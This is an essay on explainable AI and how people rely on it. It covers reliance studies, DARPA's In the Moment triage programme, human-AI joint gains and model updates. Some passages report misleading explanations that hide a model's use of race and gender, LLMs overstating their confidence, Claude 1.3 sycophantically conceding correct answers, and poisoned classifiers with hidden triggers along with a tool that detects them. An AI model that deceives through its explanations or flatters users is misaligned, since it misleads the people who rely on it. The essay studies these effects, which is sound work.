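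Someone who wants to deceive can exploit this. In *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani deliberately built a model for bail decisions that used two forbidden factors, race and gender, and then generated several explanations of it. Some explanations revealed these factors, while others matched the model's outputs closely but replaced them with correlated ones, such as postcode. People with knowledge of criminal justice were far more willing to trust the model when they saw the second type. They could not have detected the deception by reading more carefully, because those explanations left out the evidence. This is the reverse of Rudin's example, in which a surrogate made a model look as if it used race when it did not.

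Language models make misleading explanations easy to produce. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) asked almost 600 people to judge news headlines with the help of an AI system that was sometimes honest and sometimes not. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than an incorrect label with no explanation. Logically invalid explanations misled people less, so readers had some defence against bad reasoning, but much less against logically valid arguments with false premises.

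Good explanations can also lead people to trust a system too much. The National Academies cite work by Adrian Bussone, Simone Stumpf and Dympna O'Sullivan (2015) on advice for diagnosing patients. Fuller explanations increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely too much on the system, while shorter ones led them to rely too much on themselves. Atf and Lewis likewise worry about a study of claims about COVID-19, in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. That result is ambiguous, because more trust in the system would be desirable if it had correctly labelled the claims as false.

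### What people believe when a language model sounds sure

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its text, so its probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question give some measure of its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared this confidence with people's estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be right. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could from reading the explanations. In a hypothetical case, a model might give its answer a 55% probability but explain it in a way that leads readers to think it is 80% likely to be right. The study also found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges.

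The researchers then had the models word their explanations with low, medium or high certainty, and showed people the version that matched the model's internal confidence, which the usual explanations had left out. People's estimates moved much closer to the models' real accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that the models they tested rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When asked to state their confidence, the models overstated it, and on average 47% of their confident answers were incorrect. The researchers traced this partly to training, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that express no uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech point to another cause. Most benchmarks give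 no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

The way an AI words its doubt can change how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People still followed some wrong answers with the first-person wording. A developer could also abuse it by adding mild doubt to every answer, which would protect the company but not help people decide which answers to check.

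The effect of sources is harder to assess. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran another experiment, this time with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, which is user C's problem. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or whose explanations contradicted themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random, and that people who checked the citations reported less trust. The two studies are compatible if sources help people who open them and only reassure everyone else. A team that adds sources should count how many users click on them.

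Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, and newer ones are right more often. But the results concern how people read, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. Higher accuracy may worsen the problem in one respect, because someone who has checked 50 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next.

### Delegating to a system that decides as you would

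All the measures so far require knowing which answers were correct. After its Explainable AI programme ended, DARPA turned to decisions where nobody knows the correct answer. In 2021, Turek asked how to evaluate decision-making when there is no right answer, and compared the problem to radiologists outlining the same tumour differently. Because no single outline is the true one, a reasonable test is whether a system's outline resembles those of the experts. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to apply this idea to military decisions, noting that two experienced leaders may choose differently in the same situation.

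The programme concentrated on battlefield triage, or deciding whom to treat first. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines the trust studied in the programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. He contrasts this with the AI community's usual interest in technical measures such as error rates. The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their attributes as decision-makers, such as risk tolerance.

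To measure an attribute, researchers use scenarios whose options reveal it. Those in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers (2024)* consist of a situation, a question, and choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. The evaluation team later used four attributes:

- merit focus, which is how far a person gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened
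- affiliation focus, which is how far a person favours patients connected with their own unit
- personal safety, which is how far a person puts their own safety first when there is danger
- search or stay, which is how far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a contractor's account of its own work, describes how a system matches its choices to a person's profile. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the profile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medic scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. The model rates treating the victim of an attack, who belongs to another unit, at 0.9 and 0.1, and treating the attacker, who belongs to the medic's own unit, at 0.1 and 0.9. The distance from the medic's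 profile is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 for treating the victim and √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99 for treating the attacker, so the system chooses to treat the victim. The language model does not make the choice directly, and a person could check each step.

A pilot study tested the idea on 263 people without medical training, most of them recruited on Reddit. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had them make triage decisions, then showed them a simulated decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker agreed with the participant. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. The results in the study's table do not support the abstract's claim that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already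 agreed with the system. The relevant effects are far from statistically significant, and the estimates point the other way, with the absence of explanations reducing trust more among people who disagreed.

The best results so far come from military medical staff. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed data from 64 members of the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army, most of them combat medics. They assessed each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by a system set to match their profile, one set to differ from it as much as possible, and one with neither setting. Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. This is about as weak as the link between explainability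 and trust in Atf and Lewis's analysis, though the studies are too different for a strict comparison.

The figures for delegation look stronger. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the one with no setting, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, is to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. However, this forced choice does not show how many medics would hand over a real casualty to either system.

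British researchers have since run a trial with the same methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, describes how participants in Colchester and at Brize Norton reviewed triage decisions in October 2025 and said whether they would delegate to the "medic" who had made them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. Hiding this is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but the trial therefore cannot show whether people would delegate to a medic they knew was an AI system. Dstl has not yet reported results.

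In the Explainable AI programme, appropriate trust had to match how well the system worked, whereas the In the Moment programme examines whether the system matches the user. DARPA (2024) also states a wider aim of AI that "we're willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so", but agreement between user and system does little to prevent misplaced trust, because a system may share a medic's priorities and still misread a wound. The people in the pilot study had no triage training, and they gave more trust to whatever made the same choices as they did.

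Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, this kind of trust is warranted if the contract is "decide as I would" and medics reject systems that do not. But the wounded are not parties to that contract, and the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A system that reproduced a medic's preference for his own unit could therefore earn his trust by setting priorities that the Convention forbids.

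## Organising the decision so that explanations help

Two banks could buy the same loan model, with the same explanations, and get very different results. At one, officers see the score before they read the file, and they need a manager's signature if they disagree with it. At the other, officers read the file and record a decision before they see the score, then write a sentence giving their reasons, whether or not they agree with the score. The second bank will probably make better use of what its officers know, though it will handle fewer applications a day.

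The banks differ in who decides first, when the advice appears, what the officer can check, who may overrule the system and who is accountable for the result. An explanation can help only if this process gives the officer time and a reason to read it.

### What counts as a joint gain

A supplier may show that doctors do better with its system than without it, but the system might have done better still by itself. A person and a system achieve a joint gain only if they do better together than the better of the two does alone:

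joint gain = accuracy together − the higher of the two accuracies alone

Suppose officers get 80% of cases right on their own, the model gets 90%, and officers using the model get 86%. The officers have gained six points, but the joint gain is −4 points because they still do worse than the model alone.

A person and a system can do better together than either would alone only when they make different mistakes. The table shows 100 yes-or-no cases, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

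| | Person 80%, system 80% | Person 80%, system 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the system right | 16 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Disagreements the person must settle correctly for a joint gain | 17 of 32 | 19 of 26 |

When the person and the system are equally accurate, the person has to settle just over half of their disagreements correctly. With the stronger system, that share rises to 73%, even though the system is right in most of the disagreements. An officer who overrides a strong model out of general caution will therefore usually make the results worse. In practice there is less to gain than the table suggests, because the same cases tend to be difficult for both the person and the system.

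An organisation may have good reasons to keep a person in charge even when this brings no joint gain. For example, the law may require human oversight, or the measure of accuracy may leave out something that matters. The organisation should still find out how much accuracy it is giving up.

### How often joint gains appear

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

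On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse on average than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), though this loss did not appear in every case.

| Experiments | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
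| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created text, images or other open content | +0.19, not statistically significant |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was 73% accurate on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it. That judgement mattered a great deal, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis.

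The same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as LLMs. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduced the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

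As a sanity check, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the latest models. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern even though they share almost no studies. More capable models may well make joint gains rarer, since a person needs better judgement to improve on a system that is nearly always right.

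### What an explanation adds to the advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that studies favouring explanations had mostly used systems far more accurate than their users. In one study, people detected fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained advice, which was still below the 87% the system achieved alone.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online participants to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying a system that was right 84% of the time.

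On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the system's answer and its confidence, a joint gain of five points over the better of the two working alone. The other two tasks also showed joint gains. Highlighting the words behind the answer didn't increase these gains, and the beer review score of 88% was not significantly different from the score with confidence alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the harm from accepting wrong answers largely cancelled the benefit of accepting right ones. Explanations written by a person instead of the system didn't raise accuracy either, although more people found the help useful (70% on beer reviews, compared with 57% for confidence alone).

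Haag (2026) reached a similar result in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. It did not differ significantly between feature weights, examples and counterfactuals. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the practical uses that had motivated the methods.

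The generative AI analysis is more favourable to explanations, finding larger improvements over people alone in experiments where the AI gave one. But those experiments may also differ from the others in many other ways. Haag compared AI advice with and without explanations, which is a better test of what explanations add.

Turek concluded from DARPA's user studies that explanations help more when the system is wrong, which Bansal's experiment seems to contradict. The results on book reviews suggest how both can be true. Most people could recognise the system's errors in that task without help, and explaining the answer raised accuracy on those errors by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. An explanation can help users catch a mistake they are able to recognise, but it may make other mistakes more convincing. Turek also found that users prefer systems that explain their decisions,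 so a buyer who goes by preference will tend to choose explanations even where they don't improve the work.

### When people have time for an explanation

A vehicle operator avoiding a collision cannot read a paragraph about the steering policy. The National Academies conclude that people generally cannot absorb long explanations under a high workload. Long explanations belong before a decision or in a review afterwards. In the moment, the operator needs a display of the system's current action, next action and confidence level.

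Researchers disagree about how much such a display can achieve. Some think real-time information will matter more as systems learn, because users' mental models will go out of date. Others think that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate the system and will have to learn about it in training or debriefing.

Even without time pressure, people need different information at different stages. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and the reasons for a patient's score when treating that patient. A screen that always shows both makes the doctor search for the one they need.

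### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to keep people from accepting answers uncritically is to make them think about the case first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this on 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

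Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then change their answer, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient, with the last three designs combined.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
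| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The new designs made people much better at resisting wrong advice but did not improve their overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals, and the figures imply that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People who had the AI's help were also no more accurate overall than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Such designs make most sense where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

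It also has drawbacks for the user. Participants rated the systems that made them think as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Waiting 30 seconds per decision is a long time in a study where participants answered 26 questions in 15 minutes on average. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team that chose a design by user vote could easily pick the riskier one.

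The benefit also varied between people. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work went from choosing the best replacement 2% of the time to 11%, while the change for others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved at the easier task of identifying the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their results do not show that deciding first is better than a delay or a button.

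*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a study of doctors working with an LLM, gives another reason not to expect too much from the order in which the person and the AI give their opinions. Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not significant. They scored 75% with conventional resources, and the AI alone scored 90%.

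### Making an answer cheap to check

People may skip an explanation because reading it takes as much work as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers in hard mazes, because tracing the AI's route took much less work than searching for one, but had no such effect in easy mazes. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and people checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

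This may be why DARPA's teams found that explanations help only on difficult tasks, and can hinder people if they take too much effort to read. It also explains why people who don't check are not necessarily lazy. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and each wrong decision gives the loan officer 20 minutes of extra work. Checking saves the officer an average of one minute per case, so a two-minute check takes more of the officer's time than it saves, even though the applicant may lose a home because of a mistake. The bank can make the check quicker, or reward officers for finding errors and give them time to look.

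*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone, because they rarely let the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. But people can't verify a text classifier's answer from a list of the words that influenced it, because the classifier may have picked out the relevant words and misinterpreted them. In lending, "income too low" is hard to check, but if the system links to the payslip line from which it read the income, a loan officer can see within seconds whether it misread £1,800 as £1,300.

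The officer still can't check whether the applicant will repay. Checking the one fact shown may also give the officer false confidence in the whole decision. Verifiable explanations therefore suit tasks where the answer, or most of it, is already in the evidence, such as reading documents or finding an object in a picture.

Few explainable systems have given users much help in checking the AI's output. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, in which interactive systems that adapted to the user contributed most to understanding but were the least common type.

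### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

A system can also leave out the recommendation, as Tim Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* A doctor who suspects pneumonia would ask the system about pneumonia and receive the evidence for and against it, then perhaps ask about heart failure. The system gives no answer to accept, so the doctor has to weigh the evidence.

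Thao Le and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against each option than when given a recommendation. They relied less on the model when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right. Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer, and someone who considers only one possibility will receive evidence only about that one.

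Bansal's team tried a compromise in which the system recommended an answer but also gave reasons for the second most likely one. One version did this only when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain answers less often, as intended, but they still had to find better answers, and their overall accuracy did not improve. Participants were also less likely to rate the two-sided explanations as useful.

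### Dividing the work

In all these designs, the person and the system decide the same case, but they could instead do different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. The 2026 analysis found that experiments with some division of labour had better results, whether the person and system together were compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this association may reflect other features of those experiments.

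The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone, but it does show that a hospital can improve its results by changing how it assigns readings.

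One of DARPA's projects divided the work in a similar way. Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which someone has altered so that a hidden trigger makes them fail. The tool generates pictures that hint at the trigger, and a person tests the likely triggers. Turek reports that people with the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020, and recommends automated screening followed by human review.

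Dividing the work creates a risk because nobody looks closely at the cases that the system classes as safe. The organisation has to send a random sample of them to a person, which uses up some of the time saved.

### Who may overrule the system

A right to override means little if using it takes too much effort. An officer who must justify every disagreement but can agree with one click has an incentive to agree, whatever the explanation contains. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes this imbalance but requires some extra typing. If that is too slow, the bank can require reasons for a random sample of agreements.

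Responsibility for a decision should lie with whoever controls it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A radiologist with four seconds per scan and a system that is nearly always right is in this position. The hospital chose the pace and the system, so it should answer for errors that no one could have caught at that speed. The radiologist should still answer for missing what a careful reader would have seen in the time allowed.

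If managers review only the overrides that turned out badly, officers will soon stop making them. Managers should also review cases in which an officer followed wrong advice, since these are mistakes of the same kind.

### A protocol for reading chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system to help radiologists detect a collapsed lung. The system gives its answer and its confidence, and if it finds a collapse, it draws a line where it detects the edge of the lung. A radiologist can quickly check that line against the image. But if the system misses a collapse, it draws nothing, so the radiologist has no line to check. Radiologists therefore record their own diagnosis before they see the system's. The numbers below are illustrative.

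1. The hospital collects 200 past X-rays for which later scans or the patient's progress settled the diagnosis. The system reads 160 correctly and 40 incorrectly, with both misses and false alarms among the errors.
2. Twelve radiologists take part, including senior ones. Experience is not full protection: in a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists read 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.
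3. Each radiologist reads all the X-rays three times, in sessions at least four weeks apart and in random order: alone, with the system's answer and confidence, and with the line as well.
4. In the two assisted sessions, radiologists record a diagnosis, see the system's output and then give a final answer. The hospital also records the time each reading takes.
5. The analysts adjust the results to the system's normal error rate, here 5%, because the test set contains four times as many errors as ordinary work.

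The adjustment can change the conclusion, as these invented results show.

| | Correct where the system is right | Correct where the system is wrong | Test set | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 94% | 74% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Together | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 96.1% |

The radiologists outperform the system on the test set, where the joint gain is 0.4 points, but the system outperforms them in ordinary work, where the joint gain is 1.1 points. The hospital should write down what would count as failure before anyone reads the first X-ray.

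| Measure | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | The 95% confidence interval for ordinary work includes zero | The hospital does not introduce this way of working |
| Missed collapses | Radiologists miss more with the system than alone | The hospital stops, whatever the overall accuracy |
| Wrong advice | Accuracy on the system's errors is more than 5 points lower than without the system | The team redesigns the process and repeats the test |
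| Value of the line | Radiologists do no better with it than with the answer and confidence alone | The team removes the line and keeps the rest |
| Time | The median reading takes over 20 seconds longer than without the system | The hospital limits the system to X-rays that can wait |

In the invented results, the process fails because of wrong advice. When the system is wrong, radiologists read 74% of cases correctly alone but only 60% with its help, even though they recorded their own diagnosis first. Such errors are too rare to affect the overall score much. The team could next try showing the system's advice only when it detects a collapse that the radiologist has not recorded. The advice could then no longer lead radiologists to abandon a correct diagnosis of a collapse, but they would have to catch their own false alarms without the system's help.

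## Correcting and updating a model people already know

A radiologist who spots a false alarm can overrule it, but the system will probably make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray unless someone corrects the model itself. DARPA's 2016 call listed what explanations might achieve, roughly in order of difficulty. It ranked helping users to identify and correct mistakes as the hardest, and did not insist on it.

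Once people have learned where a model fails, any change to it, even a correction that improves it, may make some of their knowledge outdated.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanation

EluciDebug, the text classifier that DARPA cited as a starting point for explanation interfaces, was also an early example of a model that users could correct. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built it to sort messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball, and described it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). The program shows the words it relies on, with bars for how strongly each word points to each folder. Users correct the classifier by editing this explanation, and can add a word, delete one or drag a bar up or down.

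The classifier estimates how common each word is in each folder:

probability of a word = (*p* + *F*) ÷ (total of *p* for all words + total of *F* for all words)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The constant *p*, usually 1, keeps the probability of a word that has not yet occurred above zero. EluciDebug lets the user change *p*. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur a total of 40 times in each folder, and "goalie" occurs once in hockey and never in baseball. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 40), or 4%, for hockey and 2% for baseball, so the word favours hockey by a factor of 2. If the user drags the hockey bar up until *p* is 9, the hockey probability becomes (9 + 1) ÷ (18 + 40), or 17%, and the factor rises to 8.6.

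As the folder fills up, *F* grows and would gradually outweigh the user's correction, so the program increases *p* to match. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle that a system should always honour feedback, because people stop giving it if nothing seems to happen. They also wanted users to be able to undo any change and see even its small effects.

They tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. One group had the full program, while the other could only label messages. In the table, a perfect F1 score is 1.

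| Average result | Full program (40 people) | Labelling only (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score of the classifier they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when retrained on every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Editing the explanation worked better for the small classifier. Once the classifier could use every word, people who had only labelled messages, but four times as many, produced the best one. Messages about sport are quick to label, but loans can take years, so letting experts correct the reasons directly would be more useful for loans.

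The true advantage in understanding is probably smaller than 52%, because only the group with the full program received a list of important words during the test, like the one they had worked with. Neither group learned much about the other factor that influenced the classifier, the number of messages already in each folder. The average scores on that part were 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

DARPA wanted its teams to go beyond this work because the classifier was so simple. Each of its numbers belonged to a word, and the user could change it by dragging, whereas a neural network usually has no single number for a word such as "goalie".

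### Giving a driving system advice in words

One of DARPA's teams, at Berkeley, got round this by making a neural network express part of its decision in words. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) trained a system that turns camera images into an observation, such as "the road is wet", and the observation into a command, such as "slow down". The command then helps determine the car's speed and its path for the next three seconds.

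The system learned to link observations to commands from 5,116 driving videos. People had described what each driver did and explained it as a driving instructor might. An earlier project, *Grounding Human To Vehicle Advice for Self Driving Vehicles* (2019), had collected advice about specific scenes, such as a warning about a pedestrian with a stroller. The newer system was meant to learn general rules it could apply without a reminder.

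The rules made its driving more like a person's. When the systems were given the car's speed, the median error in the predicted path was 1.35 metres for a similar system with simple commands and 0.81 metres for one that had learned the rules. Without the speed, the error fell much less, from 2.28 to 2.14 metres.

In a simulator, the car sometimes failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain or at a stop marking on the road. It failed less often when the researchers entered "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". These sentences supplied the fact that the car had missed, so the test showed that a passenger could correct the car in the moment, but not that the car would stop at the next red light in the rain without help.

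Turek concluded more broadly from this work that advice improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone", but the evidence for this is thin. Kim and colleagues report in a supplement to their paper that they recruited 20 people online. Ten saw only how the car behaved, while the other ten saw it with explanations and also saw it before and after it received advice. Trust was slightly higher with explanations and clearly higher with advice, but the researchers give no test statistics. The people who judged the advised car had just watched it fail and then succeed, so any other repair might have raised their trust as much. Some extra trust was reasonable because the car did fail less often, but nobody tested whether these people could tell when it would fail again.

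A system that accepts advice may also accept bad advice. This problem is clear in LLMs, which users can correct by typing a sentence. When Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic challenged several models' answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long out of date, but the result is a reason not to treat an LLM's agreement as evidence that a correction was right. Correcting an LLM in a chat also does not normally change the model itself, so other users will meet the same error.

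### Robots that work out what their user wants

A system with correct facts can still have the wrong priorities. Yuan, Gao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this problem with a game in which a person commands three robot scouts (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022). The scouts look for a safe path across an unknown map while balancing four competing goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters, as a percentage, and the scouts begin by assuming that all four matter equally.

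In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume that accepted routes fit the commander's priorities better than rejected ones, and that the commander is trying to teach them. Suppose the commander accepts a fast route and rejects a slower one that explores more of the map. If speed and exploration mattered about equally, a helpful commander would probably have accepted both, so the scouts infer that speed matters a lot more.

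Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 people to three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each route, such as that it was among the fastest 1% the scouts had considered. The third saw each route's drawbacks as well as its benefits, and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities was changing.

The scouts behaved the same way in all three groups, but they learned more from people who saw explanations. By the end, the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If we ignore ties, they ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The explanations evidently helped people give more useful corrections.

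The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant here, but full explanations gave people a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed. This extra knowledge may have been hard to use, because a commander who can only accept or reject each of three routes has just eight possible replies.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to worry, since the scouts always reached their destination. The result doesn't contradict the Berkeley finding, because everyone in this study could correct the scouts and only the explanations varied. It is also unclear how well the method would handle a person's real values, because the researchers gave each participant a set of percentages to pursue. A real commander might be unable to state such percentages or might change them halfway through.

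### Why a better model can make a team worse

When a correction does change the model, users have to find out what else has changed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

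Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the new one is right on 85, and both are right on 72.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
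|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. That is only slightly above the 0.85 that two models with unrelated mistakes would score, because the new model is right 85% of the time. The 8 new errors are the dangerous ones, because they fall where users had good reason to trust the model.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with an online game in which players and an AI called Marvin decide whether boxes are defective. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Players can instead have the box checked perfectly, which earns nothing. Defects are random, so players can't learn to recognise them, but they can learn where Marvin fails, for example on blue squares.

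Applying these payments to the 100 cases shows who loses from the update.

| Player | Old model | New model, same habits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Knows exactly which answers of the old model to accept | $3.20 | $1.60 |

The careless player gains from the better model, but the player who understood the old one perfectly loses half their earnings. That player could earn $3.40 if given time to learn the new model equally well. An update can therefore do the most harm to the people who understood the old model best, which is awkward for anyone trying to help users understand a model.

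In the game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 rounds. Some players got better results because he now made mistakes only on a smaller group of the boxes he used to get wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, he began to fail on boxes he used to get right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn his weaknesses again.

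### Training a model to keep its old successes

Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were more accurate at predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most real updates involve less than a 25-fold increase in data, so their compatibility is probably higher.

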